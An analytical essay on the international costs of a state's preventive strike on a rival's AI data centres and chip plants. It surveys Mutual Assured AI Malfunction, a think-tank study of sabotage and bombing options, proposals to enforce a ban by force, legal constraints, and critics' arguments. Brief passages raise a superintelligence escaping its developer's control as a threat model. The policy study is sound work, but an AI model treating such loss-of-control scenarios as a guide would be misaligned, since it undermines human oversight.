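# The expected international costs of a preventive strike on a rival's AI facilities

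## Preventive strikes on AI facilities and the costs they could bring

A preventive strike is an attack on a target that is not about to attack, meant to stop a threat that may arise later. States have aimed such strikes at nuclear reactors. In recent years strategists have begun to ask whether a state might do the same to a rival's artificial intelligence (AI) facilities, meaning the data centres that train or run AI, the plants that make its chips (fabs), and the power supplies dedicated to either.

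A state that attacked a rival's AI facilities might face retaliation from the rival. Governments with no stake in the quarrel might also condemn the attacker, cut off trade with it or stop believing what it told them. A state considering a strike would have to weigh these losses against whatever safety it hoped to gain. Strategists disagree widely about how large the losses would be.

### Why a rival's AI might look worth attacking

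The fear behind a preventive strike is mainly about what AI may become. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match humans across a wide range of tasks, and superintelligence would far outdo them at nearly all cognitive work. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), describes two ways in which a rival's superintelligence could endanger every other state. The rival might keep control of it and use it to invent weapons that cancel its enemies' nuclear deterrents, such as sensors that reveal hidden submarines or a missile defence that no retaliation could get through. It could then dictate terms to the rest of the world. Or the rival might lose control of the system, which would put other countries in danger too. In either case, a government that waits may act too late. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (an AI safety researcher, a former chief executive of Google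 and a technology entrepreneur) expect states to sabotage the project before that point. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, on the model of nuclear deterrence.

The idea of a preventive strike on a rival's AI facilities has precedents in the nuclear age. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, so this history also includes leaders who considered a strike and decided against it.

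Other scholars doubt that AI would give any state such power. The political scientist James Fearon, in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that AGI is unlikely to give a state high confidence that it could disarm a well-prepared nuclear power in a single strike. If he is right, rivals still could not safely invade such a power after it lost the race to AGI, so it has less reason to take extreme measures. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reaches a similar but milder conclusion, that a state would have to turn AGI into wealth and military strength, which might be slow or might fail.

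These objections bear more on whether a strike would be wise than on whether anyone will try one. Karl Mueller, a specialist on preventive war who wrote another chapter of the same volume, points out that leaders act on what they believe a technology can do, whether or not they are right. He adds that a state in the lead might also attack, to preserve its advantage. And he warns against assuming that China is eager to strike American laboratories, since Beijing might be content to let the Americans develop the technology first and then put it to better use itself.

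### Large sites that cannot move

AI software is easy to copy, but the facilities that produce it are not, which makes them a better target for a strike. Training the most advanced models takes huge clusters of specialised chips in very large data centres. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) puts their electricity needs at the scale of gigawatts, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. In some regions, developers wait years for power and a grid connection. These buildings are hard to hide, and each holds a great deal of value. Mint's *Decoded* puts a conventional data centre at about 100,000 square feet, says AI sites are often much larger, and notes that they can only be built where there is enough electricity and a fast network. Chips are made in even fewer places. Only a handful of companies can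 make the processors that frontier models need, and most advanced production takes place in Taiwan.

The number of sites an attacker would need to hit depends on the country. In October 2026, Ukraine hit the data centres that housed all three operating supercomputers of the Russian internet company Yandex, according to CNA's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data centre in attack on AI ambitions*, a republished Reuters report. Mueller thinks the US AI sector is so big and varied that crippling it would take far more than a few pinprick strikes. The number of sites also affects the international costs. A government can present one raid on an isolated building as a limited act, but not a campaign against dozens of sites, which foreign governments would probably treat as the start of a war.

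### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

A pre-emptive strike is meant to forestall an attack that the striker believes is about to happen. The usual example is Israel's strike of June 1967, which destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground after Egypt had massed troops in Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. Historians still dispute whether Egypt would have attacked. The standard example of a preventive strike is Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, when the reactor had not yet started up and any Iraqi bomb was still years away.

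The distinction between preventive and pre-emptive strikes depends on timing and on the striker's beliefs, and governments have an incentive to blur it because "pre-emptive" sounds better. In 2002, the Bush administration used that word for a policy of acting against threats whose time and place remained uncertain. Much of what it had in mind was preventive by the ordinary definition.

An attack on an AI facility would nearly always be preventive, because a training run does not show that an attack is imminent. The rival may not know what the finished system will be able to do, let alone have decided to use it against anyone. An exception would be a state learning that its enemy has a working AI weapon and intends to launch it within days, but the arguments for striking early in a race to AGI do not rest on that kind of evidence.

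Sabotage is deliberate damage to an AI project by covert or cyber means, short of an open armed attack. It needs a separate term from a preventive strike, though Mueller uses "preventive attack" loosely enough to include sabotage, assassination and coercive threats. The distinction matters a great deal for how other governments react, because they can punish a saboteur only after attribution, which means establishing which state was responsible.

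### What the law allows

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, the UN's 1945 founding treaty, forbids member states to threaten or use force against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state. The Charter allows two exceptions. The Security Council may authorise force to deal with a threat to peace, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the necessary measures.

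Lawyers disagree about how literally to take those last words. On the strictest reading, a state must wait until the attack has begun. Many governments and scholars accept a looser standard, drawn from an exchange between the United States and Britain over the 1837 burning of the American steamer *Caroline*. Under that standard, a pre-emptive strike can be lawful if the threat is so immediate that the state has no other means of defending itself and no time to deliberate. Hardly any government defends using force against a danger that has not yet taken shape. Mueller likewise describes pre-emptive war as possibly legal and preventive war as usually illegal.

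The reasons for requiring an imminent threat are practical as much as textual. Outsiders can check for signs of an imminent attack, such as troop movements or orders, but any state with a grudge can claim that a rival may attack in five years. If the law allowed preventive strikes, the neighbours of every rising power would know they could lawfully attack it. As a panel of senior statesmen advising the UN Secretary-General wrote in 2004, "Allowing one to so act is to allow all." The panel said that a state with good evidence of a distant threat should take it to the Security Council, which can authorise preventive action.

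People who take superintelligence seriously can reply that if a rival's advantage would arrive suddenly and be permanent, the threat might become imminent only when it was too late to stop. The panel's answer is to go to the Security Council, but China and the United States are both permanent members, and each would veto a strike on its own data centres. The two leading AI powers therefore have no lawful route in practice to a preventive strike on each other, and a government that struck anyway would know that most states regarded this as a breach of the Charter.

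Sabotage falls less clearly under Article 2(4)'s ban on force. Many governments hold that a cyber operation counts as force when it does damage comparable to a conventional attack's. A wide range of less damaging interference may therefore break other rules, such as the duty not to intervene in another state's affairs, without breaching the ban.

### Diplomatic, economic and reputational costs

International costs are the losses that other states impose on the striker or cause through their reactions. They fall into three kinds, which overlap somewhat.

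Diplomatic costs are damage to a state's working relations with other governments. They include hostile votes, recalled ambassadors, lost seats in international bodies and allies' refusal to let the state use their bases. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the other members of the G8 group of leading economies excluded it.

Economic costs are lost trade, investment, finance and supplies, whether through formal sanctions or because firms grow nervous. Western sanctions on Russia, for example, restrict its purchases of advanced chips. In September 2026 German Gref, the head of Russia's largest bank, Sberbank, said the difficulty of buying modern processors was the biggest reason Russia lagged behind the United States and China in AI. CNA reports that Sberbank estimates the lag at up to nine months. Gref has an interest in blaming sanctions rather than Sberbank's own shortcomings, since the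 bank builds one of Russia's two main AI models. Still, a state that attacked a rival's AI and then lost access to foreign chips would damage its own programme too.

Reputational costs are changes in whether other governments believe a state's warnings and promises, and whether they expect it to attack again. These costs are the hardest to see because they may surface years later in an unrelated matter. In 2013 the British prime minister, David Cameron, asked Parliament to support strikes on Syria over its use of chemical weapons. He conceded that the Iraq war, fought ten years earlier over weapons that turned out not to exist, had poisoned public opinion, and he lost the vote. Mueller observes that reputations change slowly and that foreign audiences pick out whatever fits their existing suspicions. He also thinks that if an attack is traced to the state behind it, the victim may conclude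 that a larger war is coming. Other states could draw the same inference and arm themselves or look for new partners.

A damaged reputation often harms a country through lost votes and lost trade, so an estimate that adds reputational damage to those losses can count the same harm twice.

Military retaliation by the target should be counted separately from the reactions of third countries. The target hits back according to its strength and its appetite for risk, while third countries consider whether the attack was justified and what they would lose by opposing the attacker. The two responses can also differ greatly in size. A strike on a small country with no allies might bring almost no military reply and yet provoke heavy sanctions. A strike on a nuclear power carries a danger of escalation so great that including it would make the reactions of countries such as Brazil or Indonesia almost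 irrelevant to the total. A trade embargo by the target, however, works like any other country's embargo and counts as an economic cost.

Retaliation for a strike can add to its international costs. After the United States attacked Iran in 2026, Iranian drones damaged American-owned data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Third countries harmed in this way may well put some of the blame on the state that started the fighting.

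### Adding up the possible outcomes

No government could know beforehand how the world would react to a preventive strike. The standard way to handle this uncertainty is to calculate the expected cost, which is the sum of each possible outcome's cost multiplied by its probability.

E(C) = p₁C₁ + p₂C₂ + … + pₙCₙ

Here each C is the striker's loss in one outcome, the matching p is the probability of that outcome, and the probabilities add up to 1.

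Suppose a state bombs a rival's largest AI training centre, and other governments either accept or reject its claim that the AI was dangerous. The strike costs the state $20 billion in lost trade and goodwill if they accept the claim, and $200 billion in sanctions if they reject it. Let the chance of acceptance be 30 per cent. All these figures are invented. The expected cost is then 0.3 × $20 billion + 0.7 × $200 billion, or $146 billion.

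The formula shows which assumptions matter most. If better evidence doubled the chance of acceptance to 60 per cent, the expected cost would fall from $146 billion to $92 billion. If the evidence stayed the same but the angry governments imposed sanctions only half as severe, it would fall to $76 billion. Rare disasters can matter more than either change. Adding a 1 per cent chance that the strike sets off a rupture in world trade costing the striker $10 trillion, while keeping the relative odds of the other two outcomes the same, would raise the expected cost to about $245 billion. Two advisers who agreed on every likely outcome could therefore still differ by about $100 billion if only one of them took that remote risk seriously.

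There are good reasons to distrust an estimate of a strike's expected cost. Nobody has a series of past strikes on AI facilities from which to calculate the probabilities, so they are judgements, and the people making them may already favour or oppose the strike. Any dollar figure for lost trust is guesswork. An expected cost is also an average, which describes a policy repeated many times better than an action a state might take once.

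Even a sound estimate of these costs would give leaders only half of the comparison, since they also consider what will happen if they do nothing. Mueller cites Japan in 1941, whose rulers entered a disastrous war because they thought the alternative was worse. A government convinced that its rival was months away from permanent dominance would accept almost any diplomatic damage. International costs have the most influence on governments that are worried and unsure, as most governments are most of the time.

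### Where matters stood in late 2026

By November 2026, armies had hit data centres in two wars, one in the Gulf and one between Russia and Ukraine. Ukraine's October strikes came closest to an attack on a rival's AI. They hit Yandex's data centres and then a Sberbank site that Russian state media had named as the future home of the country's biggest supercomputer. CNA described the strikes as "appearing to target" Moscow's AI ambitions, and Euronews ran a similar headline, *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026).

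President Volodymyr Zelensky gave another reason, saying that Russia had attacked Ukrainian data centres and Ukraine was responding, as UNN's *They struck our data centers, so we responded* and Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’* (2026) report. A government's public account of its motives proves little, and Ukraine may have wanted both to retaliate and to slow Russia's AI. Whatever its motives, Ukraine was already fighting off an invasion, so it did not have to justify starting a war, and foreign governments did not have to decide whether to tolerate a peacetime attack on computers. The strikes are therefore better evidence of what damage to data centres does than of how the world would treat a state that bombed them in peacetime.

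Iran's threats have the same limit. Tom's Hardware's *Iran threatens to attack AI data centers* reports that Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, named AI data centres among the American economic targets that Iran would hit if the war resumed. He was threatening reprisal and did not suggest that Iran meant to hold back American AI.

In August, the Washington think tank CNAS recommended a scenario exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. No state is publicly known to have carried out an open strike for the declared purpose of halting a rival's AI development. A possible exception appears in *جنگ بر سر قدرت پردازش* ("The war over processing power"), from the semi-official Iranian outlet Mehr News Agency, which cites a *Time* article as listing computing infrastructure inside Iran among the year's targets. The attacker's aim and the extent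 of the damage are unclear. Covert sabotage is harder to rule out because outsiders might mistake a successful operation for an ordinary technical failure.

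## The view that some attacks would be affordable

Some strategists think a state could attack a rival's AI project at an affordable cost. They differ over whether the consequences would be minor, or severe yet worth accepting. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rest their case mainly on sabotage, which they expect to cause little diplomatic trouble. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the CNAS study of AGI, says something similar about cyberattacks but is far more worried about bombs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to halt work on superintelligence, would accept bombing to enforce an international ban, though he does not claim that the consequences would be minor.

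### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a series of steps, each more visible and dangerous than the last. First, intelligence agencies spy on a rival to learn what it is building and how far along it is. If the project looks like a bid for dominance, a state can covertly sabotage it, which slows the work without revealing who is responsible. If secrecy proves too limiting, the state can launch an open cyberattack. Leaders might then consider physical strikes on data centres, though the three think these would probably be unnecessary. In the worst case, a state could threaten assets unrelated to AI, and the dispute would become an ordinary military crisis between great powers.

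The ladder is meant to deter. If the United States and China each know that the other can ruin a training programme, neither gains much by racing for superintelligence, and most of the attacks never happen. The only harm to a state from making a threat that works is the ill will it causes. The state faces the full consequences of an attack only if the rival ignores the warning. The rival is more likely to do so if those consequences would be ruinous for the state, because it then has less reason to believe the threat.

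Less escalatory attacks are important to this argument. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write that some cyberattacks could badly disrupt a dangerous project "with minimal diplomatic fallout". They reason that the developer may never be sure anyone interfered, because such attacks leave few signs and training runs often disappoint for innocent reasons. They compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment programme and was later traced by journalists to the United States and Israel.

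History best supports this view for espionage, the mildest form of attack. In 2015 American officials concluded that Chinese hackers had stolen the records of about 22 million people from the US government's personnel office. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, said publicly that "you have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did", and Washington imposed no sanctions for the theft. Governments tolerate spying partly because they all do it. It is much less certain that they would tolerate the wrecking of a project that had cost tens of billions of dollars, and past covert sabotage is a better guide to that than past spying.

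There is also some tension between secrecy and deterrence. Sabotage that nobody notices provokes no reaction abroad, but it does not deter the rival either, because the rival attributes the failure to bad luck. To deter, a state has to let its rival know that it can disrupt AI projects and is prepared to do so. It might do this through private warnings that other countries do not learn about. But the more plainly it warns, the more likely the rival is to blame it for the next failure, even if it was not responsible.

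The paper proposes several measures to keep a clash limited. The AI powers would spell out the ladder of escalation in advance, as nuclear rivals once did, so that neither side mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a general war. Governments would build large AI data centres far from cities, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos, so that a strike would kill fewer people. States would also distinguish projects that threaten the balance of power from data centres that merely run consumer services. Inspections could help them do this, and the threat of sabotage gives each side some leverage to demand inspections.

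These measures would all lower international costs if governments adopted them. A strike on a remote site that served no foreign customers would anger third parties less. But the state that might be attacked would have to take most of the measures itself. China would have to place its data centres where an American attack would do less harm to Chinese civilians, and the United States would have to do the same for its own people. The nuclear precedent suggests that governments will sometimes accept this for their citizens' sake. Sparing consumer services may be harder, because a company can train a new model on the same kind of machines that answer its customers' questions, sometimes in the same building. A strike meant to stop only the training might also cut off hospitals and banks in countries with no part in the dispute.

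If a state escalates only when a milder attack has failed, its expected cost depends heavily on whether the early steps work. Suppose, using invented figures, that covert sabotage costs the state $2 billion in strained relations, an open cyberattack $20 billion and a bombing raid $300 billion. If the sabotage and the cyberattack each have an even chance of success, the expected cost is 2 + 0.5 × 20 + 0.25 × 300, or $87 billion. The raid accounts for $75 billion of that, although it happens only one time in four. If each early step has an 80 per cent chance of success, the expected cost falls to $18 billion.

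That second figure is probably too optimistic, because a developer careful enough to defeat covert sabotage will probably also resist an open cyberattack better. If sabotage works 80 per cent of the time, but a cyberattack launched after failed sabotage works only half the time, the expected cost rises to $36 billion. In the even-chance example, a state could cut the expected cost to $12 billion by resolving never to bomb, but the rival's project would continue one time in four, and a rival that knew of the resolution would have less to fear.

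Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) restates MAIM as partly a forecast and partly advice. The forecast is that great powers will sabotage each other's projects. It could come true even if the costs proved ruinous, because leaders need only believe beforehand that they can bear them. The advice is to build a stable system around such threats, which is sound only if the costs really are bearable. Much of the criticism of MAIM, and much of its proponents' response, concerns whether sabotage between nuclear powers would stay limited.

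### Stokes on sabotage and bombing

Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, is more cautious. In a study that CNAS published in August 2026, he considers what Washington and Beijing would do if AGI were imminent or already existed, without assuming that it will arrive soon. He divides their rivalry into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is about to achieve it, only one has it, and both have it.

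The options for attack arise mostly in the middle two phases, when one state fears being left behind. Stokes calls this the "laggard state", which could be the United States if a Chinese company made a surprise breakthrough. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes him as saying that the laggard could try to sabotage the leader's systems through physical infiltration or a cyberattack. He adds that "Cyberattacks to sabotage AGI might not provoke large-scale retaliation". According to the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg, he reasons that states already accept cyberattacks, to some degree, as normal conduct below the threshold of war.

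He claims only that large-scale retaliation might not follow, so it still could. A state might also fear other responses. China could restrict exports, expel American companies or launch its own cyberattacks on American data centres. Other governments might also stop treating cyberattacks as normal after one that set back a rival's most important national project by a year, since most of those that states have tolerated were thefts or brief disruptions.

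Stokes, however, calls attacks with missiles and bombs "the most dangerous" option (Collins, 2026, *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*), and according to Dir.bg, he thinks they carry the greatest risk of escalation. Bombing would cross a threshold that the United States and China have never crossed with each other. Stokes says that American agencies would have to weigh the risk of a general war, but Dir.bg objects that he does not work out how China would probably respond.

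Stokes also discusses stealing the technology, which would let the United States catch up without destroying anything. He thinks Washington could justify this "legally and normatively" by pointing to China's own alleged thefts of American intellectual property, though he notes that for decades US intelligence has not organised itself to steal technical secrets. Theft would probably have milder international consequences than sabotage. But it would leave the Chinese system running, so it would better suit a government that feared falling behind than one that feared the technology itself.

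The four phases affect the consequences of a strike as well as the reasons for it. In the early phases, a strike is clearly preventive, and the striker can offer other governments little evidence beyond forecasts. Once a rival has AGI, the evidence may be better, but the rival may be better able to retaliate. CNAS warns that the phases could blur together if outsiders cannot observe a clear moment when AGI arrives. A president might then be unsure which phase the country was in, and would have even more trouble persuading Brazil or India that a strike was justified.

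Stokes's recommendations are much milder than the headlines suggested. The closest to an attack, of the nine in the CNAS study, is the scenario exercise on American intervention, and its participants could all conclude that bombing was a bad idea. Other recommendations include diplomatic channels with allies and China, a better way to track progress towards AGI, and preparations to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. He also wants to keep American technology from aiding China's AI, and to soften AGI's effects on societies at home and abroad.

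Press coverage presented the exercise as a proposal to attack. According to Collins's headline, Stokes urged the United States to bomb Chinese data centres, the option he had ranked as the most dangerous. An entry in the OECD's international database of AI incidents, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), includes an AI-generated summary that calls the strikes a "recommendation". Wilkins's headline, which says only that it is time to consider strikes, is more accurate. Stokes does want Washington to take the possibility seriously. At an online event after publication, he said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such actions.

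Even the planning drew an angry response in China. Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, a commentary in a nationalist newspaper that the Chinese Communist Party controls, calls talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It also warns that the global digital order would collapse if any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids could count as strategic threats. That argument is aimed at third countries as much as Washington, since many of them own such facilities or depend on someone else's. The commentary does little to show whether Beijing would tolerate cyber sabotage, the option Stokes thinks might be survivable, because it concentrates on military strikes and a newspaper's anger is weak evidence of what the Chinese government would do.

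### Enforcing a ban by force

Yudkowsky has a different fear, that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superhuman AI under present conditions. He called this the most likely result in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*, a March 2023 article for *TIME*. He proposed a worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries, and a multinational agreement to stop the work from moving elsewhere. If a country outside the agreement were building a large cluster of AI chips, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

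His argument about costs differs from the other two. He said that allied nuclear powers should be willing to run some risk of nuclear war if that was necessary to reduce the risk of large training runs. Someone who expects the finished system to kill everybody would accept almost any sanction or broken alliance to stop it. His conclusion therefore depends mainly on how likely the disaster is, and on whether a strike would prevent it or only delay it. A government that put the danger at one in a thousand would reason quite differently from one that put it at one in two.

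The agreement still matters because it changes how other countries would see a strike. If the United States bombed China to stay ahead, they would see a great power protecting its lead. A coalition that bombed a data centre to uphold a ban could say that its own members obey the same rule. The target would also know in advance what would provoke an attack and could avoid one by stopping the banned work.

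In 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI turned this idea into a detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that capped the computing power used in training, tracked AI chips and banned research leading towards superintelligence. If a state breaks the limits, an article on "protective actions" requires members, except in an emergency, to first try measures such as trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. If those fail, members may use cyber operations, seize chips or take military action to destroy the hardware.

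Several of the draft's provisions would reduce the international costs. Members must try to spare civilians and essential services, and they may not use an attack as a pretext for taking territory or changing a government. The attacker must publish its reasons and say what would make it stop. Most directly, members promise not to treat a limited protective action as a provocation or answer it with reprisals or sanctions. If they all kept that promise, a state enforcing the ban would face almost no economic costs from other members.

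The promise would bind only the states that made it, but the draft also permits action against outsiders. A treaty cannot take away the rights of a country that never joined, and the UN Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it, so an outsider would keep its protection under Article 2(4). Scher and colleagues answer that such action would be self-defence, because superintelligence anywhere would threaten every state. That argument stretches the idea of an imminent attack well beyond what most governments accept. The draft also lets a single member act on credible evidence, with a review by the treaty's council afterwards, so one government could still start an attack on its own judgement.

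A strong coalition might avoid much of this legal trouble. If the United States and China both supported the ban, neither would have a reason to veto enforcement against a smaller country, and the Security Council could lawfully authorise force unless Russia, Britain or France objected. Authorisation can also make a war much cheaper for the states that lead it. After the Council authorised member states to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, other countries paid about $54 billion of the roughly $61 billion that the 1991 Gulf War cost the United States. But a forbidden training run would be harder to prove than Iraq's invasion, which everyone could see. The evidence would be intelligence reports and disputed technical readings, and the coalition would have to persuade people who could not check them.

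Treaty permission without the Council's backing has a less encouraging history. In the 1960 Treaty of Guarantee, Britain, Greece and Turkey each reserved the right to act alone to restore Cyprus's constitutional order. Turkey relied on this right when it invaded in July 1974, days after a coup backed by the military government in Athens. The invasion at first drew considerable sympathy abroad. A second offensive in August left Turkey holding more than a third of the island, and the US Congress imposed an arms embargo that lasted until 1978. Domestic politics and American rules on the use of US-supplied weapons also contributed to the embargo. Still, the MIRI draft bans taking territory, which is what lost Turkey most of that sympathy.

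No such agreement exists, and Scher and colleagues concede that governments lack the political will for one. CNAS records a much smaller step, an instruction from the American and Chinese leaders in May 2026 to set up a channel for further talks on AI. Better drafting could not remove the limits on enforcement either. Members might punish a small country that broke the rule with modest consequences for themselves, but if China or the United States broke it, the others would again be considering an attack on a nuclear power.

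### What the three proposals assume about costs

Stated as assumptions about other governments' behaviour, much of the disagreement becomes something that past cases can test.

| Proposal | Attacks it relies on | What has to be true about costs | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM | Covert sabotage, then open cyberattack, with strikes held in reserve | Other governments let sabotage pass, and it works often enough that bombing is rarely needed | Reactions to Stuxnet and other covert operations |
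| Stokes's options in the CNAS study | Theft and cyber sabotage, with bombing as the most dangerous choice | Cyberattacks on AI stay below the threshold of war | Responses to earlier cyberattacks |
| Enforcement of a ban | Sanctions first, then sabotage or strikes | Most governments accept the rule and believe the evidence that someone broke it | Iraq in 2003, and strikes on nuclear sites |

Some proposals share several assumptions. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that distance from cities and care to avoid disrupting consumer services would soften foreign reactions to a strike, and the MIRI draft has a similar clause about civilians. One test is how governments have responded to attacks that killed many people and to attacks that killed few. The data centre attacks of 2026 can show how far the damage spreads to customers in other countries. Strikes on nuclear sites provide evidence on a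 related hope, that other states forgive an attack more readily once it has worked.

MAIM starts from the belief that superintelligence could decide whether a state survives, but it also depends on the victim of sabotage responding with restraint. This combination is harder to check because no past case includes both parts. The more firmly Chinese leaders held that belief, the less they would treat an attack on their programme as routine espionage, though they might still hold back if they thought retaliation would only bring more sabotage. Iran did not go to war over Stuxnet, but it was much weaker than the states it blamed, and its leaders had years to rebuild. A Chinese government that thought it was months from losing the race for good would have less reason to be patient.

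## The view that the costs would be prohibitive

Several specialists who responded to MAIM doubt that a great power could bear the consequences of attacking another's AI project. An early response came from RAND, a research institute that advises the American military. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warned that the proposal could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Other critics added objections over the following months, and in September Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered several of them in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Khoja works at the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs.

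Whether a cost is prohibitive depends on what the state is trying to avoid. Burdette and Demelash examine the decision to attack in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and the version that RAND published, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, names four variables, which Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 430*. Leaders would consider how far the balance of power was about to shift, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether they expected a conflict with the rival anyway. Burdette and Demelash judge the probability of war to be low. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. The most likely attacker would then be the state already ahead, which would find it especially hard to persuade other governments that it was the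 one in danger.

The critics also doubt that waiting would be so dangerous. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others. He agrees with the CNAS study that turning it into real power would be slow. He sees no single moment at which one state could seize permanent control, and he reports that, by most accounts, Chinese experts do not see one approaching either. If he is right, a strike would bring heavy losses and prevent comparatively little.

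Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a small lead could widen very fast once AI systems did all AI research and designed their own successors, a process they call an intelligence recursion. They say that in most projections, superintelligence would follow within months or years.

### A target with nuclear weapons

China and the United States can each destroy the other's cities, so any attack by one on the other would risk nuclear retaliation. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, point out that this applies to cyberattacks as well as missile strikes. The Pentagon's 2018 nuclear posture review reserved nuclear weapons for "extreme circumstances", which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks" on American infrastructure. Wildeford and Delaney take that to cover a sufficiently damaging cyberattack,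 and they think a missile strike on an American data centre would be riskier still. Chinese leaders might prefer to risk American domination rather than nuclear war.

An attacker might also misjudge how its target would see a limited strike. Delaney notes that AI infrastructure is closely tied to a country's economy and armed forces, so the victim may see an attack on it as larger than the attacker intended. Other governments that thought the strike had brought the world closer to nuclear war would have their own reason to punish the striker, whatever they thought of the AI.

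Delaney estimates the probability of each step in this sequence, assuming that the United States is ahead. He puts the chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence at 70 per cent. If China did expect that, he sees a 60 per cent chance that it would launch attacks that set American AI back by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down. The chance of all three happening is about 25 per cent.

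The same figures imply a probability of about 17 per cent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down. Some of these cases would stop short of war, since Washington might just continue its research at better-protected sites. But China would have faced the consequences of an attack without getting what it wanted. The numbers are Delaney's own estimates, and he treats the steps as largely independent, though he notes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected a fierce response.

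Nuclear-armed states have fought without using nuclear weapons. In May 2025 India and Pakistan struck each other's air bases and stopped after four days. Ukraine has hit data centres in Russia, which has the world's largest nuclear arsenal, without a nuclear response. An attack on a nuclear power's territory therefore need not end in catastrophe, though none of the countries attacked believed it was losing a project its survival depended on. Delaney adds that strikes on AI facilities would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan. This is true, but mostly because the war would already have brought the larger costs.

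Hendrycks and Khoja answer that critics have blamed MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. They argue that rational states without any cooperative arrangement will end up escalating, and that an escalation ladder both sides understand at least gives each a chance to stop. This answers the view that the race would be peaceful if nobody had proposed MAIM, but it does not reduce the consequences a government would face for any particular strike, which it needs to know when deciding whether to attack.

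One of their own examples supports the critics' view. They note that American generals have indicated they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force, and that no cyberattack has taken down the US power grid. They use this example to show that a vague threat can deter, but the threat here protects infrastructure from attack, and a similar threat could protect data centres.

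### Judging how close a rival is

A government that attacks because its rival is close to superintelligence must first establish that the rival is close. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that MAIM relies too heavily on tracking a rival's chips, data centres and computing power. Better algorithms and new model designs can matter as much, and they are harder to see from abroad. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had developed for considerably less than American companies spent on theirs. The release surprised senior US officials, although Washington had been watching Chinese AI for years. Hendrycks, who edits AI Frontiers, later published a reply to Arnold there.

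A state may miss a real breakthrough and lose the race, or mistake ordinary activity for a breakthrough and attack a project that threatened nobody. Arnold imagines the United States seeing China stockpile advanced chips and concluding that it is surging ahead, when China is only preparing a national cloud service. A strike based on such a mistake would carry some of the highest international costs of any, because the striker's stated reason would prove false.

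Even good intelligence produces many such errors when real breakthroughs are rare. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival is on the verge of superintelligence. Its enemy's spies would raise the alarm nine times in ten if it were, and also, wrongly, two times in ten if it were not. The chance that an alarm is correct is then

0.05 × 0.9 ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 0.19

so about four alarms in five would be false. If the chance started at 50 per cent, the same spies would be right about 82 per cent of the time. The figures are invented, but they show why a cautious government would want to wait until the danger was more likely, and why waiting would leave it less time to act.

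Arnold thinks a rapid advance might leave no time at all. Knowing this, each side could conclude that the other was about to attack and that it should attack first. Closer spying would not necessarily reduce the tension, because an agency that can watch a rival's laboratory can also steal from it.

David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), argues that fully automated AI research would be too late a trigger for an attack, because a rival might go from there to a decisive weapon before anyone could respond. He objects to the timing rather than to attacks as such, since MIRI's own draft treaty allows force. A strike under MAIM would come when the evidence was worst, because developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do and can improve a finished model considerably after training. A rival could also advance in steps so small that none seemed to justify an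 attack. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, when a rival makes advanced chips or gathers large amounts of computing power in one place, which outsiders can monitor more easily.

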